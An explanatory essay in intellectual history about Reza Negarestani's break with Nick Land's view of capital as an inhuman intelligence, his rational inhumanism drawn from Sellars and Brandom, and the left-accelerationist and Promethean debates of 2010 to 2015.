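# Reza Negarestani's break with Nick Land and his turn to rationalism and Prometheanism

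## What did Nick Land claim about capital, and what did Negarestani take from him?

Reza Negarestani (born in Shiraz in 1977) is an Iranian philosopher who became known for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), a mixture of philosophy and horror fiction that owes much to the English philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land had argued that capitalism is itself an inhuman intelligence, that human beings are its temporary material, and that philosophers should welcome this. Between 2011 and 2014 Negarestani turned against him. He came to think that reason is the truly inhuman thing about us, because careful reasoning repeatedly forces people to revise their idea of what a human being is. The philosophers Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale moved in the same direction, and the label "neorationalism" covers all three. The quarrel with Land concerns an old question about whether thinking is just one more thing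 that happens in the world or something people can get right and wrong.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 until he resigned in 1998. In those years he published one book, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), officially a study of the French writer Georges Bataille, and a run of essays that looked less and less like academic papers. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group that drew on cybernetics, science fiction, dance music and occult number systems. Warwick disowned it almost at once, but it carried on for a few years. The essays were hard to find until 2011, when Robin Mackay (now Maya B. Kronic) and Ray Brassier published them as *Fanged Noumena*. In their introduction, the editors admire Land but also criticise him sharply. Negarestani is one of the four people they thank for help in compiling the book.

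### Runaway feedback

Land's thesis about capital starts from the engineering distinction between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm so that the temperature falls back to where it was. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker and each sound comes back louder until the speaker howls. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, a much later summary of his position, Land uses the governor of a steam engine as his example of negative feedback and treats modernity as a case of positive feedback.

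In "Circuitries" (1992), Land distinguishes two kinds of positive feedback, in which a system keeps amplifying itself. Some runaway processes soon burn out, while others last because they redesign the system as they go, until it becomes something different. His examples of the lasting kind include Nietzsche's will to power and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, patterns that hold together only by using up energy. Engineers mostly regard positive feedback as a fault because it tends to break systems. Land quotes a textbook statement of that view and objects that it conflates the two kinds. If capitalism is the short-lived kind, it is only a very large bubble. Land is sure that it is the lasting kind, but he gives no test for telling the two apart while the process is still running.

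He then joins this to "deterritorialization", a term the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) for what happens when something comes loose from the setting that fixed its place and meaning. For example, a peasant whose family has always worked the same fields leaves for the city and becomes a labourer who can sell his time to anyone. Usually something such as the family, the nation or the state fixes the thing in place again, which Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialization. They thought capitalism did both at once. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) Land matches the loosening with positive feedback and the recapture with negative feedback, and favours the loosening. He writes that capital is "not an essence but a tendency", in which the market steadily turns whatever a society did to sustain itself into something that serves commerce and technology.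 He concludes that revolution should move away from socialist regulation, towards more marketization and less restraint.

Deleuze and Guattari later had second thoughts. Their 1980 sequel, *A Thousand Plateaus*, repeatedly warns that letting go of everything too quickly can end in suicide or Nazism. Land regarded this as a loss of nerve. In "Making It with Death" (1993), he argues that Nazism was a politics of effort and obedience that looked little like letting go. Its followers worshipped leaders, saw conspiracies where there was only chance, and hated anything fluid or impersonal. This is a fair point about Nazism, but it does much less to show that letting go is safe.

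Worse, it becomes very hard at this stage to say what would count against the thesis. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes a passage from the 1992 book in which Land says that capitalism has never yet existed as an achieved system, because political intervention has always held competition back. In "Machinic Desire", Land similarly claims that critics have only ever criticised an early form of capitalism. A defender of the thesis can then blame any bad result on political intervention rather than on capitalism itself.

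### The death drive and the invader from the future

Land's account of where all this is heading comes from Sigmund Freud. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), Freud speculated that living things tend to return to the lifeless state they came from, and that the instinct of self-preservation only ensures that each organism gets there by its own route. Land saw this death drive as a physical process rather than the wish to die that most readers took it to be. He describes it as "a hydraulic tendency to the dissipation of intensities", and compares it to a river flowing to the sea.

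Land had already drawn on Bataille's economics to describe capital in his 1992 book. For Bataille, the basic economic fact is surplus, because energy production always yields more than it uses and the excess has to go somewhere. In Land's version, as the essay *Compositional Mutations* describes it, living things wander a maze that the sun's energy has set in motion, with death at its centre. Capitalism is the most elaborate maze so far, and the factories, cities and financial instruments it builds are also ways of using up more energy. Land calls capital "a run-away whirlwind of dissolution" in the book.

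*Drafting the Inhuman* (2011), the essay in which Negarestani began his attack, gives a clearer summary of Land's view of capital than Land ever did. On this view, people can take part in capitalism for ordinary reasons, to survive and to accumulate, and it will serve those interests for a while. But accumulation is itself the roundabout route by which energy runs down, so by taking part they help to bring about their own dissolution. Negarestani thought the view was so attractive because it gives people something to do while also offering an outcome that nobody can prevent.

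A drive towards rest seems to work like a thermostat set to zero, which would make Freud's death drive a form of negative feedback, and Land was against negative feedback. He saw this difficulty and distinguished zero as the baseline to which a regulated system returns from zero as a threshold where a system changes state, as ice does at zero degrees. For Land, the death drive aims at the threshold. The reply is ingenious, but it is hard to see what in Freud supports it, and it sets aside Freud's idea that the organism insists on dying in its own way. Land calls that idea a "security hallucination", but Negarestani would build his 2011 critique on it.

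"Machinic Desire" adds that capital thinks as well as dissolves things. Land argues that prices turn technical and economic questions into quantities that one system can compare, that credit lets expected wealth direct present production, and that more and more of this happens without anyone deciding it. He calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy's infrastructure. He uses "intelligence" to mean a capacity to explore and reach states that no one planned, which doesn't require a mind with beliefs or experiences. The editors note that he contrasts intelligence with knowledge, which he thinks of as sorting the world in advance.

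Land's most famous claim is that what people see as the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. The journalist d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that Land has long put this more bluntly as "capitalism is AI". Land reworked the idea in 2014 under the name "teleoplexy".

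The part about the enemy's resources rests on a fairly sober model that Land borrows from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, carbon molecules began as parts of the crystals' machinery, took over more and more of the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already extended the story to machines taking over from biology. In Land's version, humans take the place of the clay. This is a pretty good account of how a takeover could happen without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that markets are a replicator of that sort.

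The phrase "from the future" is harder to interpret. It could mean only that expectations have effects. Investors act today on the price they expect next year, and Land does say that money brings the future into the present as an abstract quantity. Investors could produce this effect without anything invading from the future. The Italian article *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* attributes a much stronger theory to him, in which the future is as real as the past and can interfere with the present. That theory would make the outcome inevitable, but "Machinic Desire" asserts it without really arguing for it. According to the editors, Land's 1994 talk "Meltdown" had the circuit of modernity reaching infinite density in 2012. They treat the claim as partly hype, in line with the research unit's notion of "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself true. Land may have intended it that way,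 but then it deserves little credit as a prediction.

### Why Land thought this was liberating

Land welcomed this because of his reading of Immanuel Kant. Kant held that we experience the world only through forms that our own minds supply, so we never meet things as they are apart from us. Land compared this to border control, where whatever is outside gets in only on terms set by the inside. He took from Deleuze and Guattari the idea that matter puts experience together and that the human subject is one of its products. Thinking then becomes "something that matter can do", and there is no special reason for it to stay in human heads. Land writes in "Circuitries" that brains are to thinking what medieval villages were to engineering. In Land's view, capital removes the mind's border controls when it breaks up customs and selves, and thought escapes the human subject.

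This is an extreme form of antihumanism, which covers any refusal to grant humans a special standing. Many antihumanists mean only that individuals do not make history, but Land welcomed the dissolution of the human as such. His position is also the starting point of accelerationism, a family of views that hold that the way past the present order is to speed up some of capitalism's own processes. The theorist Benjamin Noys, a critic of these views, gave them the name as a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Accelerationists disagree about which processes to speed up and for what purpose.

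Land's editors, Mackay and Brassier, found a weakness in his position that he never repaired. By the later 1990s he was treating all organised structure, even cells and rocks, as a kind of suppression. They ask on what grounds capitalism, which is also organised, could be the one thing on Earth with the power to undo it. They also point out that Land had called handing all social decisions over to the market a megalomaniac fantasy in an essay of the late 1980s, but later celebrated something very like it.

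### What *Cyclonopedia* shares with Land

In *Cyclonopedia*, an American woman arrives in Istanbul to meet someone who never appears, and finds a manuscript by Reza Negarestani in her hotel room. The manuscript sets out the theories of Hamid Parsani, an Iranian archaeologist who believes that the Middle East is a living entity and that oil is its agent. Parsani is fictional, but his philosophy is often serious.

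The device of the invented professor comes from Land's circle. The research unit had published an "interview" with the equally fictional Professor Barker, who held that the Earth suffered a trauma four and a half billion years ago when its crust closed over the molten core, and that all later matter carries the scars. Negarestani took over both the fictional professor and the idea that matter has designs of its own, which show in human history among other places. In *Cyclonopedia*, oil greases wars and economies on every side, and the people fighting over it do not understand what they are serving. One passage even has capitalism existing before humans and waiting for a host, which is Land's thesis with petroleum added. In a footnote to *Drafting the Inhuman*, Negarestani openly acknowledges that few of its conjectures would have been possible without Land's work.

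Land wrote a preface for *Cyclonopedia* that did not appear with the book. The magazine of the New Centre, a school where both men have taught, published it in May 2024 as *Other Endings*. Land presents Negarestani as an ally and praises his treatment of the Outside, Land's old name for whatever lies beyond human thought and control. In *Cyclonopedia*, Land says, the outside is "perpetually re-encountered on the inside", and by the time anyone looks for it, it has already taken over. He compares Negarestani's use of Islamic apocalyptic writing to Bataille's use of Marxism. Each writer assumes a system that claims to account for the whole of history, then attends to whatever exceeds it.

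The preface omits a difference that matters more in hindsight. Land's essays of the 1990s often suggest that you can escape by pushing hard and fast enough. In *Cyclonopedia*, Negarestani doubts that anyone can escape this way. He distinguishes being open *to* something from being opened *by* it. Someone who is open to the outside lets in as much of it as she can tolerate, so her openness is another way of protecting herself. Being opened happens to her on terms she did not choose, and the most she can do is attract it. The difference should not be exaggerated, since Land also wrote that poetry is an invasion and thought little of willpower. Still, Negarestani had begun asking what a living thing can tolerate letting in, and three years later he asked the same question about Land's account of capitalism.

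Capital also has a smaller part in Negarestani's book than in Land's story, where it is the only protagonist. In the book it appears alongside oil, dust, war and a crowd of demons, and Land himself describes the resulting politics as "violently decentralized".

### Reasons and commitments

Neither Land's essays nor *Cyclonopedia* explains much about what makes a thought correct, and Land had no wish to explain it. In "Circuitries", he responds to the worry that technology might be put to bad use by writing that "we no longer judge at all, we function". Negarestani's later position depends on rejecting that claim, and he drew on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom to do so.

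Sellars argued in the 1950s that to say somebody *knows* something is to place them in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say and others can challenge it, and not just to describe what is going on inside them. A barometer's fall and a forecaster's prediction of rain both have causes, but the forecaster can also be asked why she expects rain, and her answer may be a bad one.

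Brandom, who builds on Sellars, separates sentience from sapience in the same way. Sentience is responsiveness to stimuli, which a cat has. Sapience is the ability to give reasons, ask for them and be bound by them. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and it may be more reliable than a child. But the child who has learned the word knows that a red thing is coloured and not green all over, and she can take back what she said when someone points out a mistake. On this view, intelligence in Land's sense need not involve sapience, however powerful it is.

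Negarestani came to think that being human is an undertaking that creates commitments in Brandom's sense. For Brandom, a person who makes a claim or an undertaking commits herself to whatever follows from it, including things she hasn't thought of. Suppose a woman promises to look after her neighbour's cat for a fortnight, expecting only to feed it every evening. On the fourth day the cat stops eating, and she takes it to an emergency vet. She hadn't foreseen this when she made the promise, but she can't leave the cat to starve and still say that she is looking after it. She now understands better what she agreed to.

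## Why did Negarestani reject Land's view, and what did he put in its place?

Negarestani broke with Land in two steps. In 2011 he argued that the process Land had celebrated as inhuman was thoroughly human. He still relied on concepts Land had used, chiefly Freud's death drive, and did not appeal to reasons or norms. By 2014 he had dropped those concepts and had a different account of the inhuman.

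### A human way of dying

Negarestani took the first step in "Drafting the Inhuman", a chapter in Levi Bryant, Nick Srnicek and Graham Harman's anthology *The Speculative Turn* (2011). The chapter depends on Freud's remark, for which Land had no patience, that the organism "wishes to die only in its own fashion". A stag will die of old age if nothing kills it sooner, but it still runs from wolves. For Freud, its instincts of self-preservation serve to block every route to death except its own.

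Negarestani calls this rule "necrocracy". An organism has a limited supply of energy and a structure to maintain, and it can die only in ways that these allow. He thinks the rule also governs how organisms live, because different ways of living are only variations on the one permitted way of dying. So he sees no real openness in the endless lifestyles capitalism sells, and he thinks accelerating capitalism only moves people faster along the same course.

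His argument against Land goes roughly like this:

1. An organism dies only in its own fashion, by a route it can afford.
2. It wards off every other route.
3. Capitalism, as Land describes it, is a route by which human beings dissolve.
4. Human beings have not warded capitalism off. They have spread it across the planet.
5. So capitalism is the human organism's own affordable path to death, and it is not inhuman at all.

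Negarestani says that if capitalism really came from outside the human, the human organism would already have "ferociously warded off" the intruder. Land's best evidence was capitalism's unstoppable spread, which he saw as a sign that something other than humanity was at work. Negarestani takes the same spread as a sign of how well capitalism suits us.

Land had dismissed the first premise as a "security hallucination" because he thought organisms have no say in how death passes through them. Negarestani replies that an organism's death is unconditional, but the way it reaches death depends on conditions. If death could occur regardless of the conditions an organism sets, living things could never have formed. Since some living things do last for a while, they must return to the lifeless state through conditions that they set. He adds that this hardly gives the organism control over death,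 since it has to find a route within its capacity precisely because it can't avoid dying.

This is a decent answer to Land's jibe, but it shows only that organisms have some influence over how and when they die. Negarestani infers from capitalism's survival that capitalism was never foreign, which follows only if organisms block every foreign death. But organisms fail at this all the time, as the stag does when it runs and the wolves still catch it. Freud said only that warding off other deaths is the *function* of these instincts, and things often fail to perform their functions. In Land's story of the clay crystals, carbon chemistry gradually replaced the crystals, which could do nothing to stop it. For all Negarestani has shown, capitalism could be doing the same to us.

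Besides, many people have tried to ward capitalism off, including through strikes and revolutions. Negarestani could reply with his claim that capitalism absorbs opposition and turns it into one more lifestyle, which he counts as the organism's vigilance. But then his argument is treated as confirmed whether people resist or not. Land protected his own thesis in much the same way when he blamed every bad result on political interference.

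The meaning of "human organism" is also somewhat unclear. Freud was speculating about living bodies, and his theory was never established biology. Negarestani moves from a body to what he calls the "anthropic horizon", which includes both human bodies and human thought. He assumes, without really arguing for it, that all this has a single economy and a single path to death.

The argument is stronger as an objection to Land in particular, because Land took the death drive from the same few pages of Freud. Negarestani finds three claims there: that death is certain, that life is a detour on the way to it, and that the organism's economy determines which detours it can take. He insists that the claims only work together. Land built his picture of capital from the first two and rejected the third, so he needed to give a better reason for rejecting it than calling it a hallucination.

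Negarestani also criticises Brassier. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), Brassier tried to rescue the death drive from Land by extending it to the whole universe. If even matter eventually disintegrates, capitalism has no special part in bringing that about, and thought gains nothing by moving into a sturdier body. Negarestani grants that this damages Land's idea that people can hasten their liberation by taking part in capitalism. But Brassier's argument gives nobody a reason to stop, and Negarestani complains that his project ends up "peacefully cohabiting with capitalism on the same earth". Brassier had himself criticised Land in a 2010 talk, and he soon became Negarestani's ally.

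At the end of the chapter, Negarestani sketches an alternative that he describes as purely conjectural. Something truly inhuman would be a way of dissolving that isn't the human organism's own. If it came from wholly outside, the organism would shut it out, and if it fitted in too well, the organism would absorb it. He therefore imagines an "Insider", which enters by a route the organism can tolerate and then lets the outside break through from within. This proposal is still very close to *Cyclonopedia*, and it doesn't explain why anyone should *want* a different way of dying. Negarestani treats capitalism's conservatism as an obvious fault, but he doesn't say what would make one path better than another, so Land could have replied that he was content with the one the organism can tolerate.

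### Being human as a commitment

Three years later Negarestani answered that question in a long essay, which the art journal *e-flux* published in two parts in February and March 2014. Neither part names Land. Negarestani's target is antihumanism in general, which includes Land and many people who would object to being grouped with him. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020), which compares the two men's ideas of the inhuman, sensibly avoids treating Negarestani's position as a point-by-point reply to Land.

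In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) distinguishes sentience from sapience and takes sapience to be what makes us human in the sense that matters. He treats being human as a commitment, because taking part in reasoning creates obligations that belonging to a biological species does not. Like other commitments, it can have consequences that nobody foresaw.

The essay gives few examples, but a court that accepts only human witnesses could illustrate its argument. The judges' reason for the rule is that human beings can report what they saw, answer questions about it and take back mistakes. They also picture human beings as creatures that talk. Then a deaf woman who uses sign language asks to testify. With an interpreter, she can do everything the judges' reason mentions. They must either turn her away and abandon their own reason for the rule, or let her testify and change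 their picture of a human being.

Negarestani argues that if we take seriously the commitment we make in calling ourselves human, we have to keep revising our idea of what a human is. He later called this position rational inhumanism.

He describes the reasoning involved as "non-monotonic". In ordinary deductive logic, a valid argument stays valid whatever premises you add. In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. "She can't speak, so she can't testify" might have seemed sound to the judges until they learned that signing is a language. He also calls the reasoning "abductive", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for a kind of creative guessing, in which someone forms a hypothesis and then tests it. So no one can work out everything the present idea of humanity commits us to just by examining that idea, and people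 have to try things and see what they learn.

### Why he calls it inhuman

*The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014) is largely about where such revisions get their authority. In it, Negarestani speaks of the "functional autonomy" of reason. He accepts that the judges' thinking has causes in their brains, their education and the history of their court, but he argues that these causes don't settle whether the thinking is any good. Suppose someone objects that the judges admitted the woman only because they felt sorry for her. Even if that is true, anyone who wants to reject the argument for admitting her needs a better one. In this sense only reason can assess reason. Unlike a stone, which falls in accordance with a law, a judge can acknowledge a law, misapply it or decide that it needs changing.

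Negarestani uses "the inhuman" to mean that people can't choose where reasoning leads, however attached they are to their old picture of the human. Reason's power of revision grew out of human social practices, but it is something "over which human has no hold". He expects each picture of the human to be replaced by one with fewer familiar features, until people wonder whether "human" is still a useful word for what is left.

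This account is also the basis of Negarestani's charge that antihumanists and their traditional opponents make the same mistake. He puts it most clearly in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a summary of two or three pages. There he uses "essentialist humanism" for the view that human beings are important because they have a fixed nature, perhaps given by God or biology. The antihumanist replies that science has found no such special nature and concludes that human beings have no special importance. In the court, an essentialist might say that only people who speak should testify, because speech is the mark of the soul. An antihumanist might say that speech is just an ape making noises, so no witness deserves a hearing. Both assume that a witness's standing has to come from some essence, and neither considers that it might come from her ability to answer for what she says.

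Negarestani adds that both sides tell people what they ought to do, and so rely on norms that their own accounts of the human leave out. He says even "let it go" is a recommendation. This is a good objection to Land when he urges philosophers to welcome the dissolution of the human, but it has less force when he is only predicting it.

### Critics and builders

Negarestani is rudest about what he calls "kitsch Marxism", by which he means Marxists who have a stock reply to every proposal. When someone mentions better reasons, they ask who decides, and when someone says "we", they ask who "we" are. He doesn't extend the charge to all of Marxism, and he praises the 2013 accelerationist manifesto by Srnicek and Alex Williams as a Marxian project that is updating its commitments. He complains that kitsch Marxists only consume norms and never produce any. A critic of this kind might say that the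 court has always served the rich and that its idea of a proper answer is a form of control. She might be right about both, but this wouldn't help the judges work out how to hear the deaf woman. Negarestani argues that people can't assess the norms they have unless they develop new ones to assess them with.

Negarestani doesn't name or quote anyone, which makes the charge hard to check. It is also a little unfair to the stock replies. "Who decides?" is an excellent question for judges who assume that all witnesses talk, and if someone had asked it earlier, the court might have heard from the deaf woman sooner. Negarestani needs people to ask such questions, as long as they also help answer them.

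His view of freedom follows from this demand for construction, and his hero is the engineer. He distinguishes freedom, which he calls "the continuous unlearning of slavery", from liberation, the removal of whatever was holding someone back. The court can strike out its rule against deaf witnesses in an afternoon, but they still can't testify without trained interpreters, some way of checking the interpreters' work, and schools where deaf children learn to sign.

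He borrows here from the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, who studies how people with limited knowledge understand and repair complicated systems. These systems have many levels, and a fault at one may need a repair at another. The court's problem with deaf witnesses may be a problem with the schools. Negarestani also warns that changing how something is organised doesn't necessarily change what it does. A court could have new judges and a new building and still hear only witnesses who speak. He thinks most political projects lack this sort of knowledge, though he admits that rationalism can't replace a political project.

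### Reasoning without human beings

The essay's most ambitious claim is that an artificial intelligence could, in principle, reason without having a human body. Negarestani holds that reasoning breaks down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, and that something without a human body could acquire and combine them. He distinguishes this from the older approach to AI, which tried to write thought out as explicit rules, because he thinks such rules depend on practical know-how. He describes general intelligence as the automation of "discursive practices", the activities of making claims, drawing consequences and answering challenges.

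Suppose a machine comes before the court. It can report what happened, answer questions about its report and withdraw what turns out to be wrong, and it takes responsibility for what it says. The judges have already decided that a witness needs these abilities but doesn't need a voice, so it is hard to see how they could insist on a biological body. In the short version, Negarestani calls "human" a transferable title, which an animal or a machine could acquire by becoming a rational agent. The title brings freedoms, so anyone who grants it to a machine has to accept that the machine may decide for itself what it ought to do.

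Land also expected intelligence to leave the human body, but on his account no one would have to recognise the new intelligence. Something faster would replace the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Negarestani thinks that would be a loss of intelligence, because no one would be left who could be asked for a reason.

Negarestani asserts that reasoning can be broken down in this way but does little to show it. He also assumes that if reason is autonomous, it can be automated, which doesn't follow. Even if good arguments don't depend on anyone's upbringing, only creatures with a life much like ours might be able to make them.

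The idea of a commitment to humanity also has a gap. The woman with the cat made a promise, but nobody promises to be human. In the short version, Negarestani says that we ought to take on this commitment *if* we want to go on making sense of ourselves as human. Most people want that, but Land apparently doesn't. Negarestani can point out that if Land gives a reason for refusing, he is taking part in reasoning after all, but this works only if Land thinks he owes anyone a reason.

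The art theorist Simon O'Sullivan raises a different worry in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*. He finds the essay compelling but thinks it leaves out feeling and art. Negarestani contrasts stable communication through concepts with the unstable signals of other animals, and O'Sullivan points out that much human expression is neither. He allows that reason may go beyond the human, but says the human also goes beyond reason. A similar problem arises in the court, where a witness who can only weep may be telling the judges something that their rule gives them no way to hear. Negarestani could answer that people would still need reasons to decide what the weeping meant. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weeping mattered only as something to reason about.

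### How clean was the break?

The break looked very clean to many of his readers. Shortly before his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit* came out, Negarestani told the philosopher Fabio Gironi in an interview, *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, that many friends and readers felt betrayed by his more recent work. He was unrepentant and said that a philosopher is "a traitor par excellence".

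The essay has more of Land in it than this suggests. Negarestani writes that revision "travels back from the future", as Land had said capital does. The phrase can be explained by the judges' case, without anything moving backwards in time. When they admit the deaf woman, they discover what their old rule had committed them to, and this changes how they understand that earlier commitment. Negarestani could have said this more plainly, but he chose Land's language. O'Sullivan compares this backward-working time to what Land calls "teleoplexy", and in the 2025 polemic *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* Negarestani still sees nothing disreputable in the idea that the future in some sense informs the past.

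The 2014 essay also contains closer echoes of Land. In "Machinic Desire", Land's invader from the future has to "assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", a line that Negarestani quoted in 2011. In the 2014 essay, Negarestani describes an intelligence that "assembles itself, piece by piece" out of "us". He also says that reason's main objective is "to maintain and enhance itself", and that whatever it does to itself it ends up doing to human beings. Land could have said the same of capital. The difference is that Negarestani's process runs through people who can object to it, and their objections are part of how it works.

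Negarestani's attack on kitsch Marxism also reminds O'Sullivan of the "Cathedral", Land's later name for a broadly left-wing establishment that he accuses of holding everything back. The tone is similar, and so is the picture of a timid left standing in the way. But Land objects to the left because it interferes with the market, while Negarestani objects because it has stopped building anything.

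Negarestani came to have doubts about his own essay too. When he posted the short version, he said he now had "critical objections" to the piece but would have to leave them for another occasion.

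## How did the break figure in the accelerationism debates of 2013 to 2015?

Ray Brassier set out his objections to Land on 14 September 2010, at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London. He and Robin Mackay were about to publish Land's collected essays. Mackay and Benjamin Noys also spoke, as did Mark Fisher, an early member of Land's research unit, and two younger theorists, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. In the announcement, Goldsmiths' *CCS: Accelerationism* (2010), the organisers asked whether accelerationism had only been a mask for neoliberalism or was a position the left could still develop. Srnicek and Williams tried to develop it, drawing heavily on the work of Brassier and Negarestani.

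### Willing the end of willing

Brassier starts with Land's reversal of Kant, in which matter produces the mind and our picture of the world is a misleading by-product. But Land also makes many claims about what matter is really like, and Brassier asks how he could know. Le (2018) points out in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* that Deleuze could still claim to intuit the nature of matter, but Land could not, because he had cut thought off from reality too completely.

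Land judges a thought by whether it intensifies the process that produced it, rather than by whether it is true. On Brassier's account, this turns Land's theory of knowledge into a politics, in which the reader is meant less to believe the theory than to take part in the process.

But joining in the process has no natural stopping point. There is always something left to dissolve, and eventually that includes the person taking part. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* quotes Brassier's question about this problem: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?"

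A person can will a state in which she can't will anything without contradicting herself, as a patient does when she agrees to a general anaesthetic. But the patient wants the operation, and she relies on a surgeon who stays awake. Land offers no such further goal, only the instruction to keep intensifying. Following it is more like resolving to keep getting drunker, which a person can do for an evening before she passes out and somebody else decides what happens to her.

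Land could reply that capital carries on even if the drinker doesn't. That is consistent, but it makes it hard to see what his exhortations are for. Xenogothic compares people, on Land's view, to a car with something else's foot on the pedal. If that is right, there isn't much point in urging people to accelerate.

Brassier also objects that Land leaves no room for strategy, because he has given up any aim beyond intensification. A trade unionist might call off a strike this year so that the union can afford a bigger one next year, because she has an aim beyond the strike. Land might say that he sides with capitalists only as a means of dissolving humanity, which isn't their aim. Brassier replies that this "pretense of instrumental distance" quickly disappears. If Land does only what a capitalist would do, he is serving the capitalist's ends.

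Those ends are also very human. In a 2009 interview that Le quotes, Brassier said that global capitalism still depends on the banal psychology of its traders, managers and shoppers. Negarestani reached a similar conclusion in 2011, but his argument relied on Freud's death drive.

The point about strategy is a stronger objection to Land than the paradox, because it applies even if his goal makes sense. Two years later, in "The Dark Enlightenment", Land took up the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that companies should own and run states. This looks like just what Brassier had warned about, though it isn't obvious who was using whom. Le argues that Land still wanted capitalism to make humanity obsolete, and that his new far-right allies had overlooked this.

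### A different accelerationism

Three years after the symposium, Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, used objections like these to argue for another kind of accelerationism. He cites a 2011 essay by Brassier rather than the talk, but the objection is closely related. The objection is that if thinking is only one more thing that matter does, then everything thinks a little, and nobody can say that one thought is better justified than another. This applies to Land's own theory too, so readers have little basis for judging it except the force of his prose.

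Williams also makes the simpler complaint that capitalism hasn't delivered. Land promised the end of the human subject, but people got "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". Land usually blamed politics for holding the market back, but that explanation doesn't work well here, because competing companies chose to sell products with names like iPod and Myspace, which still appeal to the self.

According to Williams, Land confuses speed with acceleration. A train can go faster and faster without leaving its track, and Williams thinks capitalism is similar because everything it speeds up must still serve accumulation. He connects the mistake to Land's purely negative idea of freedom, in which capital is freed from human interference. Williams wants people to be able to govern themselves, and he follows Brassier in giving a broadly Kantian account of how they could. People who act on every impulse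 are not free, but they can become freer by holding themselves to rules they have reasons to accept.

He also borrows an argument from a talk Negarestani gave in New York in 2012. Land's runaway process depends on computation, which proceeds in separate steps and rounds numbers off, whereas natural processes are continuous. In a system like the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until the forecast is worthless. Williams concludes that computation can't produce the future Land expects. This is the weakest of his arguments, because rounding errors limit what a computer can predict, and a process can keep growing without predicting the weather.

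Williams calls Brassier and Negarestani the twin thinkers of "epistemic accelerationism", the project of expanding what people can know and think. Political accelerationists would use that knowledge, for instance to build economic models that help people plan a way out of capitalism. Williams cites as one precedent Cybersyn, a project of Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the early 1970s. Its designers wanted to help manage the national economy from a control room, using telex machines linked to a single mainframe computer.

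Srnicek and Williams published their "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" online in 2013. Against Land, they claim that capitalism can't be the agent of true acceleration because it now holds technology back. New antibiotics are a reasonable example. Doctors keep them in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant, so they sell badly and drug companies have little reason to develop them. Srnicek and Williams want to take over the laboratories, factories and networks that capitalism has built and use them for other purposes, rather than smash them. This position came to be called left accelerationism.

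They are just as critical of much of the left, which they accuse of "folk politics", a preference for local projects, direct action and leaderless organisations. They think these are far too small to deal with a global economy. They demand a new intellectual infrastructure, media reform and the rebuilding of class power. Critics rightly complained that these proposals were thin.

### One tradition or two?

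In 2014, Mackay and Avanessian edited *#ACCELERATE#: The Accelerationist Reader*, an anthology of more than 500 pages. It starts with Karl Marx on machines, continues through the French philosophers of the 1970s and Land's circle in the 1990s, and ends with the manifesto and related work, including "The Labor of the Inhuman" and new essays by Brassier and Land. In his review, *A Marxist heresy?*, David Cunningham describes the book as mainly an intellectual prehistory for the manifesto. Some of the earlier writers are surprising choices. The editors themselves call Jacques Camatte, who wanted people to leave the world of capital altogether, "anything but an accelerationist".

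Mackay and Avanessian present Negarestani's turn as a development within accelerationism. On their reading, he keeps Land's picture of an impersonal process that draws people towards a future they didn't choose, but with reason instead of capital driving it. This explains why the 2014 essay so often sounds like Land, but it understates the break. Negarestani wants to speed up the revision of our commitments, which is accelerationism only in a loose sense.

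### Brassier's Prometheanism

Brassier's "Prometheanism and its Critics" (2014), written for the anthology, defends the project of remaking ourselves and the world. He defines Prometheanism as the claim that "there is no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to what people can achieve or how they can change themselves. On this definition, people may still discover limits, but nobody is entitled to set them in advance.

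His main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had criticised a 2002 report in which the US National Science Foundation predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science would together transform civilisation. Dupuy follows Hannah Arendt in holding that human life is a mixture of what people make and what they are given, and he thinks we should respect the "fragile equilibrium" between the two. He illustrates this with a version of the golem legend, in which a magician creates a living being that immediately tells him to unmake it. The golem sees a disorder in creation because there are now two living creatures, one made by a man and one given by God, with nothing to tell them apart.

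Brassier asks how anyone can know where the balance lies. Dupuy approvingly cites the social critic Ivan Illich, who counted suffering and death among the fixed parts of the human condition and thought reasonable medicine should accept them. But people have had very different ideas about which suffering they must accept. For most of history, parents expected to lose some of their children, and someone in the eighteenth century could have used Illich's argument to justify accepting smallpox. Vaccines and clean water changed what parents expect in much of the world, and hardly anyone now thinks this upset a precious balance.

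Dupuy also argues that death and pain are a source of meaning, so that people who try to abolish them will lose something they can't replace. Brassier accepts that people find meaning in the face of suffering, but denies that they could find it only there. Parents who have lost a child to a disease may come to see their lives differently, and even more deeply, but that is no reason to keep the disease.

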